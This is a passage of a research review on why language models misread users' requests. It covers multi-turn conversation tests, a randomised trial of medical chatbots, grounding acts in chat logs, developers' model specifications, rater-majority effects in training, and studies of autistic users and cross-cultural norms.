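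The small loss from revealing details on maths is surprising, because GPT-5.2 dropped from 94.5% to 69.6% on maths in Liu and colleagues' test. Improvements in newer models can't explain the difference, since the older GPT-5.1 lost only one point when Tack and colleagues' user revealed details. Their user added details only twice, and introduced them with phrases like "Wait, I forgot to mention", which signal that the model's last answer was based on incomplete information. An experiment that added or removed only these phrases would show how much of the drop in Liu and colleagues' test came from the lack of such a signal.

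Tack and colleagues also tested inference separately by asking GPT-5.1 after each message what the user currently wanted. On maths, it was right 98% of the time after two revealed details and 96% after two corrections, but only 82% after two switches. For GPT-5.5 on database queries, restating the user's true current request with every message raised accuracy after switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the whole request came in a single message. Most of the 15-point loss therefore came from inferring the wrong intent, as Liu and colleagues would predict. The remaining 5 points are only five questions out of a hundred.

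Failing to infer the intent isn't necessarily a mismatch of norms, however. In one conversation, the user asks for a count of some bank customers instead of a list, and the model has to remember that they should be women born before 1950 in a particular district. Most people would probably carry those conditions over, although Tack and colleagues didn't test people. If so, a model that drops the conditions has lost track of the conversation.

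### When the assistant has to look things up

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested how retrieval affects the loss, using 750 questions that require several facts. A simulated user gave the clues one by one, for example that something "was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire". They combined seven retrieval methods with ten models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna, two Llama models, Gemma 4 31B and five Qwen models.

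Answers were 11.7% worse on average when the clues came one at a time, measured by how far their words overlapped with the correct answer. Unreliability rose by 47%. Handa and Azad then divided the loss into two steps:

full question − clues over several messages = (full question − clues in one message) + (clues in one message − clues over several messages)

On average across the seven retrieval methods, rewording the question as clues lowered the score by about 5.8 points out of 100, and spreading the clues over several messages raised it by about 0.6. Rewording lowered the score most, by 11.7 points, for a method that matches exact words, and later searches recovered some of the passages this method had missed. Much of this loss comes from search software that is sensitive to phrasing, so it shouldn't be counted as the language model misreading the user. Search doesn't explain everything,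 though, because the answers in conversation were still 11.6 points worse when both versions of a question had turned up all the necessary passages.

The drop in scores also varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores but lost 5.4 points in conversation, while Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7, although its results became much less consistent. Gemma's small loss is further evidence that this kind of conversation doesn't have to cause a large drop.

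The newest models evaluated on Laban and colleagues' original test are GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, in a September 2026 study by Li and colleagues. When instructions came in pieces, Luna's score fell by 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok's by 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. None of these studies covers the stronger models released since.

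## What happens with real users: a randomised trial and conversation logs

The simulated users in those tests eventually supply every piece of a task, but real people may not, and they also have to use what the model tells them. Health questions are a good way to study both problems, because doctors can agree on a right answer while the person asking often doesn't know which facts matter.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario also included irrelevant details, such as the student's degree subject, so participants had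 to decide what to mention. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case, and a condition on any of their lists counted as relevant.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant completed at most two scenarios, and each of the four groups produced 600 responses. In each response, participants gave a course of action and the conditions they thought relevant.

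### Two places where the answer got lost

When the models received a whole scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

The conversations show how much of the loss came before the model named a relevant condition and how much came after.

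| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, so about 26 points were lost in the first step. At least 34 more were lost in the second, between the conversation and the user's final answer. The larger loss came after a model had already named a relevant condition, so what people failed to tell the models doesn't explain the whole result.

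The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than someone picking from the model's suggestions at random. People without medical training have little basis for choosing between diagnoses, and a list of possibilities leaves that choice to them.

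The scoring may exaggerate this second loss. One match was enough for an answer to count as correct, which favoured longer lists. Participants were asked to name all the specific conditions they considered relevant to their decision, but many probably gave only the most likely explanation. If so, the question was ambiguous, and the models may have interpreted it more broadly than the participants did.

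Users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. The models alone were right in only 56.3% of cases, even when given all the facts, so better communication could have prevented only some of the users' mistakes.

### What thirty transcripts show

Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly selected transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out facts the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine never did. In a conversation about gallstones, for example, the user didn't say where the pain was or how often it came, and Command R+ suggested indigestion.

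The other 14 users gave enough information at the start, so any failures in their conversations had a different cause. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In two others, a model based its reply on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model gave a British participant part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

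Two people given the headache scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints both exchanges. The first user described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room. The second user reported "the worst headache ever", a stiff neck and trouble with light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this user to go to the emergency room.

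Bean and colleagues describe the messages as very similar, but only the second user said that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain, the condition in this scenario. The first user left this out, presumably without knowing that it was crucial. The first message still contained enough to warrant concern, since GPT-4o's reply to the second user named meningitis as a possible cause of such symptoms. A careful listener would have asked the first user how the headache began. Both sides contributed to the failure, but only the model could be expected to identify that question.

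The research team has described its results in both ways. In its online summary, the team blames the chatbots, saying they "provide inaccurate and inconsistent answers". In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the senior author, Adam Mahdi, says the AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it.

The trial can't show which of these descriptions is right. Random assignment makes it a strong test of whether these chatbots helped more than people's usual sources, and the comparison with the models alone shows that much of the trouble starts when a person is involved. But adding a person changes both the facts the model receives and who has to use its answer. One way to separate these causes would be to have doctors reply in place of the model through the same chat window. If doctors drew out the missing facts and participants then named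 the right conditions, the problem would lie mainly with the models. If participants did just as badly with doctors, it would lie more with the participants or the task. Participants were also acting out a written case, and someone with real stomach pain may find it easier to say where it hurts.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often support claims about medical models with scores on exam questions, so Bean and colleagues tested whether such scores predicted how well people did with the models in their trial. They took 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a standard set based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the human pass mark of about 60%, but their scores on a topic were largely unrelated to how well their users did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than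 20% of its users answered correctly on the scenario.

The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge and consulted each of the three models, for 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both much more often than the real participants did.

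The simulation also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real users scored only two or three points higher at choosing an action. Simulated and real scores for naming conditions were unrelated. The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten runs either all chose the right action or all chose a wrong one.

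Two models did much better together than a person and a model, which looks like a mismatch. But GPT-4o may simply be better than most people at picking out medically important symptoms, even when prompted to act as though it knows no medicine. No human played the assistant, so the experiment lacks two of the four possible pairings. The simulated patients also scored 34 points below the models that saw the whole scenario, which suggests that conversation lowered scores even without a human in it.

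Simulated users also differ from people in tone and style. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found that models playing users were always polite and mostly formal. Real users had a neutral tone about 95% of the time and used formal and spoken styles about equally. Tests that use only polite, well-formed requests therefore include few messages like the ones people send.

### Newer models

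The trial's conversations date from August to October 2024, and far stronger models have since replaced all three that Bean and colleagues tested. OpenAI told reporters that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version, according to The Star. One of the trial's authors writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies with newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

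Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested newer models with scripted patients. They wrote four cases that open with a vague or harmless-sounding message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", and reveal the danger later. They ran each case once with each of three models from July 2026: OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

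In nine of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. Eight of the 12 first replies asked at least three questions relevant to urgency, but often alongside or after the advice. For the sore leg, all three models suggested treatment for a muscle strain before asking about the risk of a blood clot. They were more careful when the opening message was "chest hurt", which sounds alarming by itself.

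A short instruction to ask the most important questions first reduced the nine cases to zero. Since the models could hold back their advice when told to, their failure to do so earlier looks more like a default behaviour than an inability. The instruction was less successful at getting them to ask the right questions, which seems to be a separate skill from recognising that a question is needed. When a patient reported vomiting, only one of the three models asked about existing illness or medication in its first reply, though the patient was a diabetic who had skipped insulin.

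The scripts fix the patient's side of the conversation, so any difference between the two conditions comes from the models or from random variation between runs. For the same reason, the scripts can't show how real patients would respond. A real patient who reads advice about food poisoning may close the chat before reaching the questions.

### Grounding in everyday conversations

Conversation logs avoid the artificiality of scripts and acted cases. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied three collections of English conversations. WildChat and Bing Chat record people talking to OpenAI models. In MultiWOZ, a person plays the assistant and helps another person with tasks such as booking a hotel. The researchers sorted what each side did into three groups of grounding acts:

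- Advancing acts move the conversation on as though both sides understand each other. They include the expected next reply, an acknowledgement, and a follow-up such as "Can you make it longer?"
- Disambiguating acts deal with uncertainty before it causes trouble. A speaker can clarify or ask for clarification, or can "overrespond" by giving more than the other person asked for.
- Addressing acts deal with a misunderstanding that has already happened. A user can correct the model (a repair), put the request another way (a reformulation), or start a new session with the same request (a restart).

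GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of the researchers on a small sample.

The paper's best-known result is that models initiated clarification a third as often as the human users they were talking to, and made follow-up requests a sixteenth as often. Clarification made up 6% of users' turns and 2% of models' turns. But the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the clarification figure doesn't show that models did worse than people in the same role.

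The difference in follow-ups is better evidence. Users made 15.6 times as many follow-up requests as models did, but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants did. This comparison is also uneven, because an assistant has to ask for the dates to book a hotel, while a model can write a poem without asking anything.

Models also handled uncertainty differently from human assistants, overresponding in 45% of their turns compared with 5% for the people in MultiWOZ. Asked to "make this shorter", a model might return a trimmed memo, a one-paragraph version and a list of what it cut. This can save the user a question, but the reply is longer and the user has to find the right part.

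The rates of repeairs and reformulations add up to 23% of users' turns with models and 7% with human assistants. WildChat users with several sessions restarted a request from the previous half hour in 10.7% of their sessions.

Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, the chance that a user had to address a misunderstanding rose from 12% initially to 30% if the previous turn had also addressed one. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. One failure may cause the next, as happened in Laban and colleagues' tests when models kept relying on an early guess. But some tasks are hard throughout and some users are harder to please, which would produce the same pattern even if one failure didn't cause the next.

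The logs can't show which side caused a failure, because they don't record what the user meant at the start. A user who writes "I meant JavaScript, not Python" has noticed that the reply doesn't match the request. Whether the model is at fault depends on what the user had already said and what a good listener could have inferred from it. Other users rephrase because they have changed their minds or dislike the answer.

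### Can the request alone predict trouble?

Shaikh and colleagues also trained a program to predict, from a user's message alone, what the user would do after the model's reply. It scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the wording of a request predicted trouble only weakly. Prediction should have been easier if most failures came from requests that no assistant could have understood. What the program missed could depend on the reply, the user's unstated aims or chance, though a better program might find more in the wording.

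They used the forecasts to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 real requests. For some, the program correctly predicted that the user would soon have to clarify something or fix a misunderstanding. A model passes these by asking for clarification first. For others, it predicted a follow-up from the user, and a model passes by offering one itself. The rest needed neither, so the model should just answer.

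The seven models, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They almost always just answered, so they were right about 96% of the time when no question or follow-up was needed and about 2% of the time otherwise.

Some of those answers may have been good. RIFTS classes "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request that calls for clarification, but many people who type that would be happy with a list of common causes. Its labels for what a model should have done are based on what one user did after one reply, so the benchmark can't show that asking would have worked better. It does show how strongly these older models defaulted to answering. When Shaikh and colleagues used their forecaster to decide when to tell a small Llama model to clarify or follow up, the model's score rose to 54%. As with the medical scripts, the model could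 ask but seldom did so without being told to.

### How people write to models and to each other

If people write differently to models than to other people, some failures could begin with the user's idea of what a model needs. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared customers' messages to human agents with messages to a chatbot. Another model scored the messages to human agents as 14.5% more polite and 5.3% more grammatical, with slightly more varied vocabulary. The two sets did not differ significantly in how informative or clear they were. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) notes similar findings from earlier work, in which people reserved softened, indirect requests for human listeners.

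These customers seem to have dropped courtesies rather than facts. That counts against the idea that people leave out important details because they make less effort for a machine, at least in customer service. But the comparison isn't randomised, and people who contact a chatbot may have different problems from those who reach a human agent.

Zhang and Yu then tested whether the change of style makes a model less accurate. They trained a small model to identify what customers wanted, using 13,000 messages to human agents, and tested it on messages to chatbots. Adding terse and formal rewrites to the training data improved its accuracy by 2.9%. Rewriting the chatbot messages to look like messages to people lowered accuracy by 1.9%, perhaps because the rewriting removed useful clues. The unfamiliar style did reduce the model's accuracy, but the effect was small.

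Two earlier experiments help separate the effect of what people believe about a partner from the effect of how the partner behaves. Zhang and Yu describe an experiment in which customers of a chat service wrote longer and more complex messages when they knew a human was involved. Sayres, Hao and colleagues, in a 2025 study of health chatbots, describe another in which dermatologists pretended to be a chatbot. People sent the dermatologists more messages and answered more of their questions than people did with a language model. Belief affected how people wrote, but people also responded to a partner who behaved like a doctor, even when they thought it was a machine.

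### Leaving things out and expecting to be asked

Logs of health conversations contain many requests that leave out relevant facts. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,000 real conversations. Users often asked for advice first and added their medical history afterwards, if at all. One user asked how to lower a test result and only later mentioned that a doctor had said it was genetic and untreatable. More than half of the conversations ended after one exchange, and researchers can't tell from a log whether those users were satisfied, misled or fed up.

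Users also phrased questions in ways that narrowed the answer. About 23% of messages about treatment were leading questions, such as whether a particular drug would work for a condition. Two doctors reviewed 75 of these and agreed that 18 asked about an inappropriate treatment. In the Oxford trial, some participants similarly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. A model that answers only the question asked can follow the instruction exactly and still leave the user worse off.

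Some users keep trying after a failure. Paruchuri and colleagues found that users who disagreed with the model were about as likely to disagree again as to end the conversation. They suggest that these users may be trying to correct a misunderstanding or pressing the model to agree. Fewer than 2% of conversations contained any disagreement or other negative reaction, far below the rates of repair and reformulation in Shaikh and colleagues' logs. The rates differ partly because of how the categories are defined, since a user can rephrase a question without objecting to anything.

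Users can reasonably leave facts out of a first message. Patients are used to doctors who ask questions, and doctors rely on the answers. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Someone who begins with "my head really hurts" may be doing what patients usually do, which is to state the problem and let the expert decide what else matters. Bean says in The Star that the burden shouldn't necessarily fall on users and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do.

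Hardly anyone has tested whether users hold this belief. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), which recorded people's thoughts during real conversations with models, found that the thoughts differed from the messages and that models had difficulty inferring them. This confirms that users leave a good deal unsaid, but not that they were waiting for the model to ask. One participant in Bean and colleagues' trial deliberately withheld information to check the model's suggestions against it later.

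*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that what users leave out depends partly on the model. In a blinded experiment, 130 people discussed their own health questions with two chatbots in random order. Unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash asked nothing in 90% of its first replies, while a version trained to seek context asked specific questions in 88% of its first replies. People answered those questions with details about themselves, such as that a rash itched painfully. With the unmodified model, they more often asked it to expand on its answer or changed the subject.

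Since the same people used both chatbots, differences between people can't explain the result. The chatbot that asked questions also showed them in a column separate from its answers, so the layout may have helped. The experiment measured how people talked and how satisfied they were, not whether they reached a correct diagnosis.

The separate column was a response to an earlier round of testing, in which only one of ten people directly answered the chatbot's questions. The chatbot tested then gave long answers with questions at the end or in the middle, and people often skimmed past the questions. One man noticed them but didn't realise the chatbot needed his answers, and thought the reply "just ends with some rhetorical questions to consider".

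## Whose conversational norms models follow: developers' rules and studies of autistic users

The man who took a chatbot's questions for rhetorical ones had learned from other people what a question at the end of a reply usually means. Models have conversational norms too, and they pick up some of them from their training text. Others come from developers, who write rules for interpreting requests and train models on the judgements of human raters.

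### What developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document on how their models should behave, and neither company wants its models to read instructions purely literally. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says a model should consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording. If a user pastes in only an error message, the model should infer that the user probably wants an explanation. But it shouldn't do more than the user asked. If someone asks how to handle a difficult colleague, the model should give advice and must not message the colleague itself.

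*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic's model should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving one word could be too literal. A user who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content, so substantive edits would be too liberal. "Make this shorter" falls somewhere between these examples, because an editor has more licence to cut when shortening a text than when improving its flow.

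No document can list every such case, so both companies tell models to assume a typical user. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being", and to avoid trivial clarifying questions. Askell and colleagues ask for the most plausible interpretation. This is a sensible default when a model knows nothing about the person, but users whose habits are far from average will have more misunderstandings than others, even with a model that follows the rule perfectly. OpenAI also tells models to consider context and the user's history, but the history helps only if there is one and the model learns the right thing from it.

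When a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to give a robust answer or make a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions "as appropriate". It wants more caution when a mistake would be hard to undo. For instance, if a user asks a model to delete old promotional emails, the model should suggest archiving them instead.

OpenAI has since revised its document. Its *Model Release Notes* list changes in August 2026 to the rules on teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, among others, but none to how models should interpret unclear requests. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. The documents are therefore better evidence of the norms developers intend than of the norms models follow.

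### When a new model takes requests more literally

Anthropic's advice to customers shows that these norms can change from one model to the next. *Claude 4 best practices* says that Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely than earlier ones, so customers who liked the older models' "above and beyond" behaviour might now have to ask for it. *Prompting best practices* later listed "literal instruction following" among the differences between Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, and the guidance for Claude Opus 4.8 covers the same topic.

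Suppose the manager is used to an older model that tidied the headings when it shortened her memos. If a newer model only shortens the text, she may think it has become worse at understanding her, when it is doing exactly what she typed. If literal readings came only from weakness, they should fade as models improve, but here a developer trained for precision on purpose. This is some evidence against the simplest deficit account, although a company has an interest in describing a limitation as precision, and a prompting guide provides no measurements.

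Newer models also seem to need fewer written rules. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding tool for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. *A field guide to Claude Fable 5*, also from Anthropic, gives one person's impression that the quality of Fable's work now depends on how well that person can clarify what the model would otherwise have to guess. The two observations are consistent, because a more skilled model needs less advice on how to write code but still needs the user to specify which of several reasonable results they want.

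### What ratings reward

Raters usually judge answers to requests that someone else wrote. They don't know what that person meant, so they are likely to reward what they would have meant by the same words. Training can then make a model follow an interpretation almost every time, even if only a modest majority of raters favored it.

In a common method, a program learns a score *r* for each answer from raters' choices between pairs of answers. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two scores:

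P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Suppose 70% of raters prefer a memo with trimmed wording (A) and 30% prefer one without its staffing section (B). The formula then gives A a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Further training pushes the model towards answers with higher scores, while a penalty keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. If the model used to produce A and B equally often, and β is the strength of the penalty, its new odds of producing A are:

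odds of A = e^(0.85/β)

With β at 0.2, the odds are about 70 to 1, so the model trims the wording almost 99% of the time, even though 30% of raters wanted the section cut. With β at 1, the model would match the raters' 70–30 split, but each user would get one version or the other by chance.

Real training is less crude than this because the scores can depend on context, so a model could learn to cut more when the user mentions a one-page limit. But where the context gives no clue, the model follows the majority's reading. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) make the related objection that such methods fit models to individuals or to an aggregate of individuals, and not to the changing rules of a particular group.

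### Autistic people who use models

Many autistic people prefer direct, literal language, so they should notice if models favour the majority's conversational habits. The studies so far report that many autistic users are satisfied with models. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which autistic people found models courteous, clear and easy to understand, and said that using them gave a sense of agency.

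*Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication* (Haroon, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) describes a focus group whose members asked models for help with unruly customers at a café or a conflict with a sister. It also cites a study by Jang and colleagues in which autistic participants preferred asking a model to asking a person because it was more private, convenient, available and affordable. These advantages would appeal to almost anyone, so they are little evidence of whether the models shared the participants' norms. The praise for clear language is more relevant to that question.

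An early tool shows how help with communication can favour one side. In *TwIPS*, Haroon and Dogar (2024) had eight autistic people try a texting app built on GPT-4. One feature explained the tone and meaning of incoming messages, another predicted how the recipient would react to a reply, and a third offered a softer version of any reply the app flagged as blunt. Asked how much they wanted to keep each feature, on a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the explanations an average of 6.25, the predictions 5.88 and the softer rewrites 5.13.

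With only eight participants, these differences could easily be due to chance. But the order makes sense if people would rather understand others than have a program change how they sound. The participants preferred clear and direct communication. Some described masking in their own texts, and the rewrites would make masking easier. They could ignore the app's advice and send the original, but the app only suggested changes in one direction.

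There is less research on models misreading autistic users. Haroon and colleagues cite work by Acheson and colleagues in which disabled students trusted models less because of the models' assumptions about disability. Most of this research is about helping users with other people's messages, so it can't show how well models follow autistic users' own instructions.

### Who gets the blame for a literal answer

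Haroon and colleagues tested more directly whose style a model favours. They had GPT-4o write 300 two-line dialogues in which the second speaker is literal or blunt. An autistic co-author and two autistic advisers revised them. In one, the first speaker asks, "Did you check if there were tickets left?" and the second replies, "Yes, I checked." In another, the first speaker says that "his words cut like a knife" and the second asks whether anyone is bleeding.

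The researchers then asked GPT-4o, in the role of a communication expert, which speaker needed to improve: the first, the second, both or neither. They repeated the question with a note that one speaker was autistic, with an instruction to take "a neurodiversity-informed stance", and with both. The table shows how often the model chose the second speaker alone.

| Type of dialogue | No addition | Autism mentioned | Neurodiversity stance | Both |
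|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect request | 69% | 46% | 37% | 12% |
| Figure of speech | 76% | 44% | 9% | 1% |
| Blunt remark | 77% | 70% | 60% | 53% |

The model almost never chose the first speaker, even though someone who wants to know how many tickets are left could ask. Mentioning autism sometimes produced odd reasoning. In a few explanations, the model reasoned that the second speaker should give more detail because the first might be the autistic one.

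The large drops show that the model could judge the same dialogue differently, so its usual verdict looks more like a default than an inability. However, an instruction to take a neurodiversity-informed stance nearly gives away the desired answer, so the 1% may show that the model followed the instruction rather than understood the dialogue better. The literal speaker also always spoke second, and the model may partly have blamed whoever gave the unhelpful reply. Dialogues in which one person asks a plain question and the other hears a hidden criticism would help show how much of the blame was for speaking literally and how much was for replying unhelpfully.

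The result for blunt remarks is harder to call bias. In one dialogue, someone thinking of taking up photography is told not to get their hopes up, since their painting phase didn't last. That remark could hurt whether or not the speaker is autistic.

In a second test, GPT-4o wrote 50 conversations about conflicts between partners, then chose one partner in each to be autistic and revised the conversation to fit. It tended to portray the autistic partner as rigid, unempathetic and to blame for the conflict. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and newer models may judge such conversations differently.

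### Four simulated students

Park and colleagues looked for similar assumptions in a simulated group assignment. GPT-4o-mini played four students who had one afternoon to choose a topic and finish the work. In each of the 120 runs, the researchers added "autistic" to one character's traits and made the others aware of it. Each character was the autistic one in 30 runs. After every conversation between two characters, both answered questions about how it had gone.

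Non-autistic characters reported difficulties in 58% of their conversations with an autistic character and in 43% of their conversations with each other. The researchers also asked both characters in the mixed conversations what effect the other's neurotype had.

| Answer about the other character's neurotype | Autistic characters | Non-autistic characters |
|---|---|---|
| It caused difficulties | 76% | 35% |
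| It led me to treat them differently | 39% | 77% |

Park and colleagues conclude that the model attributes the breakdown mainly to autistic characters and leaves non-autistic characters to repair it. The percentages alone don't establish this. Autistic characters could report more difficulties because non-autistic people are hard for them to read, which is half of what Milton's thesis predicts.

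The characters' explanations are better evidence. The characters described the autistic students as struggling with hints, getting overwhelmed and needing patience or reassurance, but described no comparable needs in the non-autistic students. One answer called a supportive approach "often necessary when communicating with someone on the autism spectrum". In these explanations, the autistic student causes the difficulty and the other person is responsible for dealing with it.

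Each run had only one autistic character, so the simulation can't show whether the model expects autistic people to understand one another, which would be the clearest sign of whether it assumes a mismatch or a deficit. Questions that name autism as a possible cause also encourage the model to come up with an effect. The statistical tests treated each answer as independent, although earlier conversations in a run influenced later ones. The 2020 story chains had the same weakness.

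### Coaching the non-autistic partner

The same small model runs NeuroWise, the practice program that Tang and colleagues tested. It plays Alex, an autistic person who expects pizza on Friday night, but the user comes home with Thai food. Fifteen non-autistic adults saw explanations of what Alex might be experiencing, suggestions for what to say, and a bar showing Alex's stress. Another 15 had the conversation without this help.

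Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that most communication problems would go away if autistic people followed typical social rules, and that people with good intentions don't need to change how they communicate. Average agreement fell by 0.63 points with coaching and rose by 0.30 without it. Coached conversations were also shorter, with a median of 8 turns rather than 11, and left Alex about as stressed as uncoached ones. Participants rated the explanations slightly more helpful than the advice on what to say.

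The coaching seems to have changed how people explained a difficult conversation, at least for a few minutes. It is unclear whether it helped them understand autistic people, because they practised only with GPT-4o-mini's portrayal of an autistic person. In Park and colleagues' simulation, the same model portrayed autistic people as dependent on others' help. Tang and colleagues say that future versions should involve autistic collaborators and that researchers still need to test whether the effects carry over to real partners.

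### Learning a rule that nobody states

A model's defaults would matter less if it could pick up the norms of the person or group it was working with. Wynn and colleagues tested whether models can do this, using 48 arbitrary rules that a model was unlikely to have seen in training, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". In each test, two models that knew the rule discussed hard exam questions with a newcomer that didn't. They shared their reasoning if the newcomer's message followed the rule, and otherwise replied only "No response."

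A newcomer with a record of the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even when it used a frontier model. It did better when a second model analyzed the examples and edited its messages, but success varied widely with the type of rule and the editing model.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the established members habits that weren't rules. For example, the group might require a certain symbol in every message, while one member also tended to use a made-up word. The editing models often copied both. The better they followed the rule, the more they also copied the habits.

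The models kept copying even when it hurt their performance. The researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave some members time-wasting habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. With Gemma 4 31B, previously the best editing model, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues point out that children also copy pointless actions, but less so when copying has a downside. The finding about children comes from other experiments, though, and nobody has tried this game with people, who might also copy everything if the only reply they got was "No response".

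The manager's memos pose the same problem. Suppose a model has seen a dozen of her shortened versions, all without the staffing section and all in blue type. Her deputy knows that only the missing section matters. A model that hasn't learned her norm might copy both details, or copy neither and keep getting the memo wrong. Different norms may have caused the original misunderstanding, but it could keep happening because the model is weak at learning norms.

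### Norms that differ between countries

Groups of people also differ in the norms they expect a model to follow. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) separates norms between people, which a model needs to know when it gives advice, from norms for the model's own conversation with a user. In Chile, for instance, people may arrive slightly late to a party but not to a business meeting, which matters to a model only when it gives advice. A Canadian norm against raising personal wealth or politics uninvited could apply to the model itself.

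They wrote 40 prompts for each norm in an existing collection and used other models to judge whether the answers broke any relevant norm.

| Model | Norms between people: country not named | Country named | Norms for the model: country not named | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

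All three models broke fewer norms from Western countries such as the United States, Britain and Sweden than from China or South Korea. Naming the user's country made a clear difference only to Gemini's advice about norms between people. This suggests that the errors came partly from gaps in the models' knowledge of norms or in how they applied it, and not only from defaulting to Western norms when no country was named.

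These rates don't describe everyday use, because some prompts deliberately pushed the models to break a norm. Cheng and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and say human experts still need to check the judging models, which may have cultural blind spots of their own. The three models tested are now well behind current ones.

### One model and several kinds of user

If a model's norms are closer to some people's than to others', comparing "humans" with "models" can hide the people whom the model misreads. Suppose that when users ask a model to "make this shorter", 80% usually want every point kept and 20% usually want whole points dropped. Each user means what they usually mean 90% of the time, and the model follows the majority's habit 90% of the time. As in the earlier example with two readings, partners with the same habit agree 82% of the time and partners with different habits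 agree 18% of the time.

The model then understands majority users 82% of the time and minority users 18%, which averages out at 69%. Two people chosen at random agree only 62% of the time, because some pairs have different habits, while two copies of the model agree 82% of the time. The skill-only limit from the pairing test is therefore:

√(0.62 × 0.82) ≈ 0.71

The mixed pairs are barely below it, at 69%. A researcher who looked only at these averages would find almost no mismatch between people and models, even though the model misreads a fifth of users more than 80% of the time.

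This doesn't explain the tangram experiment, where students did far better with one another than with GPT-5, so they had something in common that the model lacked. But for indirect requests, bluntness and manners, the studies by Haroon and Cheng and their colleagues suggest that groups of people differ from one another, and that models are closer to some groups than to others.

An autistic user who says exactly what she wants might work well with a model that follows instructions literally, then ask it to check an email and read in its feedback that she sounds too blunt. To find out how common this is, researchers would have to give autistic and non-autistic users the same model, let them make their own requests, and ask whether the results were what they meant.

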